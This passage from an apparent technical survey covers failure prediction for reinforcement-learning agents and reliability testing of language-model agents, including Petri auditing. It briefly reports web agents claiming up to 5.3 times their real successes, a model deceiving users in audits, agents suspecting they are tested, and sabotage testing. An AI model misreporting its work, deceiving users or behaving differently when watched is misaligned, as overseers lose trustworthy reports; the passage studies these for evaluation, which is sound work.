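The drop for parking is to be expected if the agent kept improving. About 60% of the logged failures in both tasks no longer occurred, but in the humanoid task nearly as many new ones replaced them, so the humanoid's share hardly changed. For DonkeyCar, the finished agent failed more often than the log indicated. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because Xu and colleagues reran each scenario only once.

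When the labels in a log are out of date, a report that lists the logged failures as current will include many that no longer occur, and a predictor trained on the log will learn to predict some failures that have disappeared. Rerunning every logged failure takes little time. The 132 failures in the parking log would take about 66 minutes at 30 seconds each. The tester should also rerun a sample of the passes, although few of them will have become failures, roughly one in 220 for parking.

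### Imagining the whole episode

INDAGO's predictor estimates the probability of failure directly from a layout and does not use what happened during the logged episodes. Xu and colleagues developed DreamTest, which learns from every step in the log. It uses a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen next from the current situation and the agent's action. DreamTest also learns to imitate the agent, so it can predict an entire episode without running the agent or the simulator.

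At each imagined step *t*, the model predicts *d*ₜ, the probability that the episode ends there, and *y*ₜ, a failure score for an episode ending at that step. The score for the whole episode is

score = sum over all steps of (probability of reaching step *t*) × *d*ₜ × *y*ₜ

Suppose an imagined parking attempt lasts at most three steps:

| Step | Chance of reaching it | Chance of ending there, *d* | Failure score, *y* | Contribution |
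|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.045 |

The score is 0.425, and most of it comes from a likely collision at the second step. DreamTest simulates several episodes for each scenario and averages their scores. It weights each step's failure score by the chance that the episode ends there, because the model learned to recognize failure only from the last step of each logged episode. A failure score from partway through is informative only if the episode is likely to end at that step. Using the plain average, the highest value or the last value instead gave worse predictions on all three tasks.

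Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with five earlier kinds of predictor. The prediction scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, based on the rerun labels. For the last two columns, each method proposed 50 scenarios, and a failure counted as new if its scenario matched no failure in the log.

| Task | Random ranking | Best earlier predictor | DreamTest | New failures, best earlier method | New failures, DreamTest |
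|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.120 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | 0.066 | 0.177 | 0.198 | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| DonkeyCar | 0.128 | 0.304 | 0.422 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

DreamTest's prediction scores were 97%, 12% and 39% higher than those of the best earlier predictor, and it found 29%, 22% and 79% more new failures. The counts of new failures come from groups of ten models whose predictions were averaged. For the humanoid, both gains could be due to chance. Its starting pose probably determines most of the outcome, so imagining the rest of the episode adds little. When Xu and colleagues removed the imagined episodes but kept the same trained model, the prediction score on the original labels hardly changed for the humanoid, but it fell from 0.393 to 0.177 for DonkeyCar.

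DreamTest's parking score was 0.156 on the original labels and 0.120 after the rerun, which left fewer failures to find. The lower score doesn't mean its predictions were worse, because the result went from six times as good as random ranking to almost nine times as good.

A failure counts as new even if its scenario differs only slightly from a logged one, so the counts may include many near-copies. Xu and colleagues also grouped the failures by the agent's behaviour, and DreamTest usually covered the most groups. The exception was a genetic search on DonkeyCar that started from logged failures. On average, 33 of the roughly 37 failures it found were exact repeats, and the new ones nearly all belonged to one group. Xu and colleagues suggest that accurate predictions kept the search close to the dangerous roads where it began. Ranking a fresh pool of random roads found an average of 12.2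 new failures in about five groups.

DreamTest is worthwhile mainly when episodes are slow. For the parking task, training ten models one after another takes about 200 minutes, and a search takes another 30 to 60. Random testing found about one failure in 100 episodes, so it would need about 1,450 episodes to match DreamTest's 14.5 failures. If an episode takes less than about ten seconds, random testing will probably find that many failures sooner. Later searches on the same agent can reuse the trained models, which favours DreamTest.

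DreamTest's score is useful for ranking scenarios but is not a probability, because Xu and colleagues deliberately showed the model more failures than the log contained. A tester could still try using the score in place of *f* in the square-root rule, where only the relative values matter. Xu and colleagues did not test this, and in their DonkeyCar results the imagined car sometimes keeps driving past the point where the real one would crash, which pushes scores towards zero. This need not change the ranking, but a scenario with a score near zero would get almost no tests, and a very large weight if the agent failed in it. Raising every score below 0.01 to 0.01 would keep all the weights at 10 or less.

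## Making a testing method work on different agents

A tester who doesn't have the training log of the agent under test may still have thousands of results from another agent that does the same job. Reusing those results can save a lot of work if both agents have trouble with the same scenarios.

### What the agents must have in common

The formula that Uesato and colleagues use for versions of one agent also describes the ideal case for two separate agents:

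*f*(*s*, *θ*) = *g*(*s*) × *h*(*θ*)

As before, *g* is how hard the scenario is and *h* is how prone the agent *θ* is to failure, so agents that fit the formula differ only in overall skill. Suppose agent A is a crude parking program with *h* = 0.4 and agent B is a polished product with *h* = 0.004.

| Layout | Difficulty, *g* | Agent A fails | Agent B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours, angled approach | 0.5 | 20% | 0.2% |
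| One neighbour | 0.1 | 4% | 0.04% |
| No neighbours | 0.01 | 0.4% | 0.004% |

A failure predictor trained on agent A will give probabilities 100 times too high for agent B but still rank the layouts correctly. The error matters only if the tester uses the probabilities themselves, for example by testing every layout with a predicted failure probability above 10%.

Real agents don't have to fit the formula exactly for a ranking of scenarios to carry over from one agent to another. It is enough that whenever one scenario is more dangerous than another for the first agent, it is also more dangerous for the second.

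Agents with opposite weaknesses do not meet this condition. Suppose agent C parks using a camera and has trouble in the dark, while agent D parks using ultrasound and has trouble detecting thin posts.

| Layout | Share of ordinary use | Agent C fails | Agent D fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, no post | 20% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Bright, thin post | 5% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Bright, no post | 75% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

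A predictor trained on agent C will choose dark layouts, where agent C fails in 10% of tests, about five times its overall failure rate of 2.1%. Agent D fails in only 0.1% of tests on dark layouts, compared with 0.6% on random layouts, so testing agent D with this predictor finds failures at one-sixth the rate of random testing.

*Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes tests in the CARLA simulator in which two driving agents responded differently as a gap in the road was narrowed. TFv6 did not enter the gap below a certain width, while BridgeDrive tried to drive through at any width. Very narrow gaps are therefore a sensible place to look for collisions by BridgeDrive, but not by TFv6.

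### How much agents share in practice

The evidence on whether different agents share failures is mixed. Results from one agent should help testers find, in other agents, the large clusters of failures that Lin and colleagues saw across training algorithms, but probably not the isolated ones.

Even agents from the same training program can fail in different scenarios. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* tested 20 game-playing agents on scenarios in which another agent had failed. About 88% of them also failed in Space Invaders, but only about 25% did in Breakout. All the agents had learned with the same algorithm and settings, so their differences came from chance during training.

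Two agents will fail in some of the same episodes by chance. If one fails in 60% of a task's episodes and the other in 50%, both will fail in about 30% even if their failures are unrelated. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) compares actual overlap with chance overlap for a robot directed by the language model GPT-6 Astra, which handed parts of each task to one of two smaller learned policies. Of 510 episodes, 164 failed with both policies, close to the roughly 168 expected if failures within each task were unrelated.

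For this robot, results from one policy help predict which tasks will be hard with the other, but not which individual scenes will be. The causes also differed in the episodes where both versions failed. With one policy, the robot lost an object more often while the language model was directing the lifting and carrying (58 times) than while the smaller policy was in control (37 times). With the other policy, the numbers were 42 and 53. A repair that works for one version may therefore do little for the other, even in an episode where both fail.

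### Correcting the predictor during the test

Yang and colleagues start with a predictor trained on a stand-in agent and correct it as results come in from the agent under test. When the tester can afford many episodes, their intelligent resilience testing works as follows:

1. Run the stand-in agent in a large number of scenarios, up to a million in the experiments, and train a neural network to predict its failures. Each training batch contains as many failures as passes, because the network would otherwise see too few failures.
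2. With probability *ε*, draw a scenario from the operating distribution and run the agent under test in it.
3. Otherwise, keep drawing scenarios until the predictor gives one a failure score above a threshold, such as 0.5, and run the agent in that one.
4. After every 5,000 episodes, train the network on all the results so far from the agent under test. Two passes through the data are enough, because longer training could erase what the network learned from the stand-in.
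5. Return to step 2 with the updated predictor.

Yang and colleagues choose scenarios with a rule that explores at random with a fixed probability. They call this Bayesian optimization, a term that usually refers to methods that explore where a model is most uncertain.

The rule has a practical advantage over most guided searches, because the tester knows how likely it was to choose each scenario and can calculate the importance weights. Call the scenarios above the threshold the critical region, and let *c* be its share of ordinary use. The weights are

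inside the critical region: 1 / (*ε* + (1 − *ε*)/*c*)

outside it: 1/*ε*

With *ε* = 0.2 and *c* = 5%, the weight for critical scenarios is 1/(0.2 + 0.8/0.05) = 1/16.2, or about 0.062, and the weight for all others is 5. Critical scenarios appear in the test about 16 times as often as in ordinary use, and all others a fifth as often.

Suppose 1,000 episodes produce 40 failures inside the critical region and one outside. The estimated failure rate is (40 × 0.062 + 1 × 5)/1,000, or about 0.75%. Two-thirds of this comes from the single failure outside the region, so the estimate is very uncertain. The critical region changes whenever the predictor does, so the tester has to recalculate *c* each time. Yang and colleagues use the weights only to correct the training of predictors when tests are few, not to estimate failure rates.

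### Results on three tasks

Yang and colleagues tried the method on three simulated tasks. In PredatorPrey, three agents must catch a prey among obstacles before time runs out. In CoopNavi, three agents must reach landmarks without colliding. In BipedalWalker, a robot must cross pits, stumps and grass without falling. The stand-in was a different version of the same agents in the first two tasks and an agent trained with a different algorithm in BipedalWalker.

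The table compares the predictor before the test and after 150,000 episodes, with *ε* = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5.

| | PredatorPrey | CoopNavi | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.081 → 0.156 | 0.119 → 0.592 | 0.182 → 0.267 |
| Average precision of a random ranking, at most | 0.033 | 0.079 | 0.103 |
| Precision at the threshold | 0.058 → 0.248 | 0.137 → 0.639 | 0.172 → 0.353 |
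| Recall at the threshold | 0.555 → 0.240 | 0.368 → 0.514 | 0.411 → 0.270 |
| Precision when recall is 0.5 | 0.062 → 0.117 | 0.115 → 0.653 | 0.151 → 0.209 |

Yang and colleagues don't report the score of a random ranking, which is about equal to the failure rate. The table's upper limits on that score come from their precision and recall figures, because precision divided by recall is never lower than the failure rate.

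The predictor improved on every task, most in CoopNavi. The relative gain was smallest in BipedalWalker, the only task where the stand-in was trained with a different algorithm. One task is too little evidence to conclude that the algorithm caused the smaller gain, so these results give little evidence about agents trained in different ways.

The fall in recall is a more practical concern. In PredatorPrey, the predictor flagged 55.5% of the agent's failures before the test but only 24% afterwards, so most failures ended up outside the region that the search concentrates on. Recall fell because many scenarios that the predictor had previously flagged now scored below the threshold of 0.5. The ranking did not get worse, since precision at a fixed recall of 0.5 nearly doubled. With a threshold of 0.3 and *ε* = 0.05, recall ended at 0.705, but precision was only 0.080. The higher threshold therefore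 suits a tester who wants many failures quickly, though lowering it reduces the risk of overlooking some.

### What the results leave open

According to Yang and colleagues, the method guarantees full coverage of the failures because it always draws some scenarios from the operating distribution. The guarantee holds only as the number of episodes grows without limit, and random testing offers the same one. With *ε* = 0.2, failures that the predictor overlooks take five times as many episodes to find as with random testing. If such failures make up 1 in 10,000 ordinary scenarios, the method needs about 150,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one, which is the full length of these experiments.

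Leaving out the random scenarios altogether is worse. With *ε* = 0 in BipedalWalker, average precision rose to 0.233 after 25,000 episodes but then fell to 0.201, and recall at the threshold ended at 0.045. The predictor selected its own training data, which probably covered less and less of the task.

The method finds failures much faster than random testing. By the end of the PredatorPrey test in the table, about 20% of the method's episodes should end in failure, at least six times the rate for random testing. Yang and colleagues compare its failure discovery only with that of random testing. A direct comparison with fuzzers would have been useful, because fuzzers beat random testing on some tasks but not on others.

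It is also unclear how much the stand-in contributed. In 150,000 episodes, the search collects thousands of failures from the agent under test, and a predictor trained only on those might do just as well. The stand-in should matter most early in a test, when there are few results to learn from.

### Combining several predictors when tests are few

A neural network has too many adjustable numbers to learn much from a short test. For this case, Yang and colleagues combine predictors from three agents and adjust only their proportions:

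*f*(*s*) = *α*₁*f*₁(*s*) + *α*₂*f*₂(*s*) + *α*₃*f*₃(*s*)

The proportions *α* cannot be negative and must add up to 1. They start at one-third each. After each batch of episodes, the method trains a copy of each predictor on the new results and mixes the copies in the current proportions. It then looks for new proportions that bring the original predictors as close as possible to that mix. The method uses importance weights when training the copies, since the batch contains far more critical scenarios than ordinary use does.

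The table gives average precision for this version and for the version that fine-tunes a single predictor.

| | PredatorPrey | CoopNavi | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One predictor, fine-tuned for 10,000 episodes | 0.104 | 0.213 | 0.208 |
| Three predictors in equal proportions, before the test | 0.129 | 0.468 | 0.195 |
| Three predictors, adjusted for 10,000 episodes | 0.146 | 0.541 | 0.223 |
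| Only the predictor trained on the agent under test | 0.151 | 0.668 | 0.214 |

The last row shows a problem with the comparison. One of the three predictors had learned from the agent under test, while the fine-tuned predictor started from a stand-in agent. In PredatorPrey and CoopNavi, the three predictors in equal proportions beat the fine-tuned one before the test began, so most of their advantage did not come from adjusting the proportions.

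Over 150,000 episodes, the adjustment raised the proportion of the agent's own predictor from 33% to between 93% and 100%. The method can therefore identify a predictor that fits the agent, but a tester with an unfamiliar agent has no such predictor. A fairer experiment would leave out the agent's own predictor. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs at least one good predictor, or several that combine into a good one.

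Correcting with importance weights does not always improve results. In CoopNavi, it raised average precision from 0.509 to 0.658 at a threshold of 0.5 but lowered it from 0.566 to 0.481 at a threshold of 0.1.

Whether 10,000 episodes counts as few also depends on where the agent is tested. At 30 seconds each, they take about three and a half days, which is reasonable in a simulator. But the first adjustment comes after 5,000 episodes, so a tester with only 500 runs of a real car would never reach it. More frequent adjustments are possible, but Yang and colleagues did not report any.

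*Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) similarly assumes that the performance of the self-driving car under test is a weighted average of the performance of several stand-ins, which can range from aggressive to cautious drivers. A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest inputs. If three stand-ins hit thin posts in 1%, 2% and 4% of attempts, no weighted average of them can describe a car that hits posts in 10%. A weighted average also can't describe a car that is far more reliable than all three, although it may still rank the scenarios correctly for that car.

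### Fixed suites of tests that are hard for many agents

Instead of adapting the tests to each agent, a tester can choose them once and give every agent the same ones. This keeps the results comparable and avoids a new search for each agent. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2025, presents a way to build such a suite, called multi-policy test case selection. It takes candidate tests from any failure search, runs a group of policies on each one and applies three rules:

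- Solvability: at least one policy must pass, or the test is rejected.
- Difficulty: the score of a test is the share of policies that fail it. If 12 of 15 fail, the score is 0.8.
- Diversity: the tests go into a grid according to how differently the policies behave and how confident they are at the start. Each cell keeps only its most difficult test.

The experiments used four small video games and counted a failure if the agent lost within ten steps. The candidates were at least 20,000 failures that MDPFuzz had found by testing one policy. The table shows how often 20 other policies failed the selected tests.

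| Game | Tests selected with one policy | Tests selected with 15 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 42% | about 47% |
| Breakout | 24% | about 40% |
| Seaquest | 50% | 61% |
| Space Invaders | 88% | about 94% |

Using 15 policies to select tests helped in every game, but a filter can only choose from the candidates it receives. Results were better when an evolutionary search looked from the start for tests that many policies fail. In Seaquest, the other policies then failed 92% of the selected tests instead of 61%.

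Choosing tests by difficulty alone produces a poor suite. In Asterix, a single policy accounted for 91% of all passes on the 2,500 most difficult tests, so such a suite mainly measures whether an agent plays like that policy. The grid spread the passes almost evenly across policies. In Space Invaders, it also increased the number of different observations per test from about 2 to 31, though in Breakout it slightly reduced the number. Even a varied suite can be too hard to compare agents well, because a test that nearly every agent fails provides little information about which one is better.

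Building a suite takes many episodes. The evolutionary search ran 1,000 rounds of 200 candidates with 15 policies, or 3 million short episodes. At 30 seconds per episode, a parking suite of that size would take almost three years on one computer or ten days on a hundred. A smaller group of policies may be enough, since each extra policy adds less than the one before. Adding a third policy raises the highest possible difficulty score from 1/2 to 2/3, while adding a sixteenth raises it by only 1/240.

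The policies that selected the tests and the policies that took them all came from the same training program and had similar skill. The results are therefore good evidence that a team can reuse a suite while training and comparing versions of its own agent, but they don't show whether the suite would work on an agent with a different design.

### Choosing a few tests that rank agents correctly

Sometimes the tester already has a large set of tests and needs a smaller one that gives nearly the same scores. Morrill, Walsh and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*, present a method for this called RPOSST. It first runs a group of known agents, the tuning agents, on every test. It then looks for a few tests, and a weight for each, that make the following error small:

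error = | score on the small set − score on the full set |

RPOSST treats the choice of tests as a game between two players. One picks the tests and their weights, and the other picks the tuning agents for which the error is largest. The second player can also change how much each test counts towards the full score, because a developer's priorities may change. The resulting set of tests should work reasonably well even for agents that are hard to judge.

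Suppose three racing agents each drive against three opponents. The table gives their win rates.

| Agent | Weak opponent | Medium opponent | Strong opponent | Average of all three | Average of weak and strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Q | 100% | 90% | 50% | 80% | 75% |
| R | 40% | 5% | 0% | 15% | 20% |

Using only the weak and strong opponents gives an error of at most 5 percentage points. Each of the other two pairs gives an error of 25 points for agent P.

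The guarantee extends to new agents that are mixtures of the tuning agents, because the error for a mixture cannot exceed the largest error among the agents that make it up. For example, an agent that drives like P in half of its races and like Q in the other half has a full score of 65% and a short score of 62.5%. But a new agent that always beats the weak and strong opponents and always loses to the medium one has a full score of 67% and a short score of 100%, an error of 33 points.

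Morrill and colleagues tested RPOSST on a simple passing game, two sets of computer poker players and the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They repeatedly held out 20% of the agents, used the rest to choose the tests and measured the error on the held-out agents. In Gran Turismo, RPOSST reduced 46 opponents to two and chose the same two in 90 of 100 repeats. One was a weak driver that separated the worst agents from the rest, and the other won about half of its races. Testing against these two identified the same three top agents as testing against all 46.

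The poker results are the most encouraging for testing agents with different designs, because the players came from a public competition rather than one training program. On the 2017 entries, RPOSST had a much smaller error than the next-best method on the players that were hardest to judge. But the dataset had only 15 players, so each repeat of the experiment held out just three.

A simpler method often did nearly as well. It gives the selected tests equal weight and picks the set with the smallest worst-case error. With 46 opponents there are only 1,035 possible pairs, so a tester can check all of them on an ordinary computer.

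In a second Gran Turismo experiment, the agent lost a point for a collision. With this scoring, all the methods had larger errors and performed about equally well. This matters for resilience testing, where collisions are usually the main concern. RPOSST is also designed only to reproduce an average score, so it works well for shortening a comparison between agents but doesn't replace a search for failures.

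### Conditions for carrying tests over

Each method depends on a different kind of similarity between the new agent and the ones already tested.

| Method | When it should work on a new agent |
|---|---|
| Unchanged predictor from a stand-in | The same scenarios are the most dangerous for both agents |
| Predictor corrected during the test | Some failures are shared, and the tester can afford enough episodes to learn the others |
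| Several predictors in adjustable proportions | Some combination of the predictors ranks the new agent's failures well |
| Suite of difficult tests | The new agent has weaknesses that are common among the agents used to select the tests |
| RPOSST | The new agent's scores are close to a mixture of the tuning agents' scores |

The last three methods depend heavily on which agents the tester starts with. Morrill and colleagues recommend a varied group of skilled and unskilled agents, preferably made similarly to the agents that will be tested later. If those agents could come from other makers, the group should also include different designs.

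A tester can check most of these conditions by building the predictor or suite from all but one of the agents and trying it on the one left out. It is most informative to leave out the agent whose design differs most from the rest, because a method that fails on that agent will probably also fail on an unfamiliar one.

To check whether an unchanged predictor works on a new agent, testers can run the agent in 300 scenarios that the predictor flags and 300 random ones. If the new agent has the same weaknesses as agent C, it will fail about 30 times in the flagged scenarios and six times in the random ones, which is a clear sign that the predictor works.

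An agent like D would probably pass all 300 flagged scenarios but fail in about two of the random ones. Agent B, which is simply more reliable, might also pass all 300. To tell the two cases apart, the tester needs to find where the new agent fails, either by continuing to run random scenarios or by searching without the stand-in's predictor.

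## Stress testing language-model agents

A parking scenario is a list of numbers, so a tester can move one parked car by ten centimetres and rerun the agent to see whether it comes closer to a collision. Suppose the car park also has a language-model agent that reads customers' emails and uses software tools to change bookings and issue refunds. Its scenarios are written requests, and the difference between two requests can't be measured the way a distance can. This affects both the search for failures and the estimate of how often they occur.

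### How language changes the test

Some researchers design tasks with adjustable difficulty. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a partly filled timetable and tools for looking up what might fit in the gaps. The tester can make the task longer by adding gaps and harder by adding decoys. A decoy fits its own gap but breaks a rule for the whole timetable, such as a limit on the total price. Average scores for 13 open models ranged from 0.6% for the smallest version of Qwen3.5 to 84.9% for the largest. A tester can use these settings to map where an agent starts to fail, but real requests to a booking agent have no such settings.

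The operating distribution is also harder to obtain, because engineers can measure how drivers arrive at a car park but can't list everything a customer might write. To test public conversations as a substitute, OpenAI researchers took about 100,000 from the WildChat collection, had five models write a new final reply to each, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour with estimates from real use. They suspected that old conversations might not bring out the same failures, because people now use these models differently. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI also has it reply to de-identified conversations from a recent deployment. This is probably closer to ordinary use, but only a company with such records can do it.

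For some tasks, a program can still check whether the agent succeeded, for example by confirming that the right customer received the right refund. Writing a program that detects dishonesty is much harder, so testers often have another language model judge the record of the episode. The judge's verdicts depend on its instructions. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, labelled 65 records by hand for signs that an agent suspected it was being tested. A judge that scored one quality at a time agreed with their labels better than one that scored every quality at once.

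Repeated runs of the same task can also end differently, even when the tester turns off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes the remaining variation to causes such as rounding differences and changes in server load. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that the agent will succeed again.

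### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent succeeds with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, then over *k* runs

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

chance of success every time = *p*^*k*

Researchers call the first quantity pass@*k* and the second pass^*k*. They can be very far apart.

| Success rate per run | At least one success in eight runs | Eight successes in eight runs |
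|---|---|---|
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 70% | 99.99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

An agent that issues refunds for a car park without supervision must succeed on every run, whereas a programmer who can try eight solutions needs only one that works. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, the agent needs a success rate of 98.7% per run.

The figure of 43% applies when every task is equally hard. Suppose one agent succeeds in 90% of runs on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but the second succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of tasks. If repeats of a task are independent, differences in difficulty can only raise the result above 43%. The second agent is also easier to manage, because its owner can find the tasks it fails and give them to a person.

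Revealing occasional failures takes many repeated runs. An agent that fails a task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row. Even eight successes in eight runs leave a 95% upper bound of 31% on the failure rate for that task. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) covers how to choose which tasks deserve more runs after a few have gone well. Its goal is to find missed failures, whereas most methods for choosing tests are designed to estimate an average.

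### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser's team built the broadest set of measures. They first released the study in February 2026 and later extended it to 15 models:

- from OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 with two reasoning settings, and GPT-5.5;
- from Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash;
- from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7.

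The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The other 24 tasks in the original airline set were left out because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent ran every task five times, and also faced five rewordings, changed data formats, and tools that had a 20% chance of failing. The twelve measures cover four dimensions.

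| Dimension | What it covers | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, actions and cost | Low agreement in results across all models |
| Robustness | Success with faulty tools, changed formats and reworded instructions | Little harm from faults and formats, but many models still sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Better-matched confidence in recent models, but no clear gain on GAIA in telling successes from failures |
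| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Fewer violations in recent models, with wrong charges or refunds the most common |

The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. It improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that greater ability does not automatically make agents reliable.

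Part of that conclusion depends on the formulas. For each task, the consistency of results is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A weak model can therefore score well by failing predictably, which may help explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Using only five runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0 but would average 0.2.

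Safety stays out of the overall score because an average could hide rare, serious harm. The safety score is itself an average, though:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

An agent that does the most serious kind of damage in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, so a buyer should also ask for the number of serious violations. An agent that commits no violations in 26 airline tasks could still commit one in every 1,000 requests.

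### Reworded requests and faulty tools

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) used metamorphic testing to check how rewording a request affects an agent. The booking system should end up in the same state no matter how a customer asks for a flight, so a program can compare the final records and ignore the agent's wording. The 20 tasks covered scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The stronger changes to the requests also added irrelevant details and corrections partway through.

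With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, as failures rose from 5 to 19 in 160 episodes. GPT-4o did about equally well at 82 times the cost. Gupta also made tools time out, reject calls or return incomplete data. An agent that only acted and observed the result recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that also wrote reflections on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that simpler agents cope better with stress, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Under the stronger rewording, the two designs differed by only three successes in 80 episodes each.

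### Changed websites

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. They built ten websites with 149 tasks and ran each task normally and with six disturbances. The agents used eight models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GLM-4.6V and Qwen3-VL-235B. A program checked each task at several points, so an agent could earn partial credit.

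| Condition | Checkpoints passed, average of eight models |
|---|---|
| Normal website | 54% |
| Clutter and decoys in the page's code | 50% |
| Actions that fail 35% of the time | 46% |
| Resized, rotated or displaced elements | 46% |
| Pop-up windows | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page explains this | 31% |
| Some buttons need a double click, without explanation | 26% |

Graduate students passed every checkpoint in every condition, so the tasks were solvable. They needed about eight steps when a task required a double click and nothing on the page explained this. In the same condition, the models averaged between 82 and 98 steps, close to the limit of 100, so some of them may have run out of steps before finding the answer.

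Trying again can fix a click that does nothing, but not if the agent keeps single-clicking a button that needs a double click. The agents also misjudged their own results, and in the worst case claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they had. A car park that lets its booking agent close a customer's request needs to check the booking record before the request is closed.

### A game with hidden rules

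In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested agents in a game where they had to explore a grid, collect three pieces of a key and leave through a door. The agent saw only the surrounding 5 × 5 squares, sometimes with errors. Moves could fail, hazards could spread, and some squares had undisclosed effects. Looking further ahead used up energy. The table gives the share of 50 games that each model won at each grid size.

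| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The ranking changes with grid size, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that different strategies suit different conditions. But with 50 games, most of the success rates have a margin of error of 12 to 14 percentage points, so chance could explain most of the changes among the top four. The order also depends on the measure used. Among the models that won more than one game, GPT-5 mini took the fewest steps on average at every size, but the average includes only games it won, which may have been easier.

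None of these disturbance suites includes models from late 2026, so the success rates probably understate what the best current agents can do. The suites also use a fixed list of disturbances. If a booking agent refunds anyone who mentions a lawyer, for example, testers will discover this only if the list includes a customer who mentions one.

### Automated auditing with Petri

A language model can search for such failures by writing scenarios and changing them in response to what the agent does. Anthropic released an open-source tool for this, called Petri, in October 2025. It works as follows:

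1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of the situation to create.
2. A language model called the auditor invents the details, plays the user and makes up the results of the agent's tool calls.
3. The agent under test responds, and the auditor chooses its next message accordingly. It can also return to an earlier point and try another approach.
4. A third model, the judge, scores the record for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests.

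For the booking agent, the seed could be a customer who tries to get a refund for someone else's parking. The auditor might begin with a normal question and later claim to be the other customer's assistant. Going back to try a different message resembles the tree search in adaptive stress testing, but the auditor has no model of how likely each message is. A failure therefore shows that the agent can behave this way, but doesn't show how often customers would see it.

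Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the collection to 181 seed instructions. Each of two auditors used every instruction once, which gave 362 records per model, and three judges scored every record. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall, while Grok 4 deceived users unusually often. Anthropic notes that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seed instructions invite each kind of behaviour.

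Even comparisons between models need care, because the auditor has a different conversation with each one. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the background material an auditor receives can change which behaviour the auditor brings out. A developer who compares two versions of an agent should therefore keep the auditor, its instructions and the judge the same.

Developers already use these audits to assess releases. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had its best results yet on an automated audit. It later found a slight regression in Mythos 5.1. The third version of Petri separates the auditor from the agent under test, so users can change either one. It also connects to Bloom, a tool for examining a single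 behaviour in more depth. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to make the tool independent of any AI company.

Longer audits find more problems. Ahlqvist and colleagues raised the auditor's limit from 30 turns to 235 and let it explore several branches of each conversation. The worst branch was more concerning than the single conversation from a normal audit. Picking the worst of many branches makes an agent look worse, a problem that selection-aware stress testing tries to correct.

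### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

An audit can show that a failure is possible, but a developer also needs to know whether it will occur among millions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this from a sample that may contain no failures. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This distinguishes a query that fails once in 10,000 replies from a safer one that fails once in a billion, even though both look safe in an ordinary test.

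The forecast concerns the riskiest queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for large *n*, the score

−ln(−ln *Q*(*n*))

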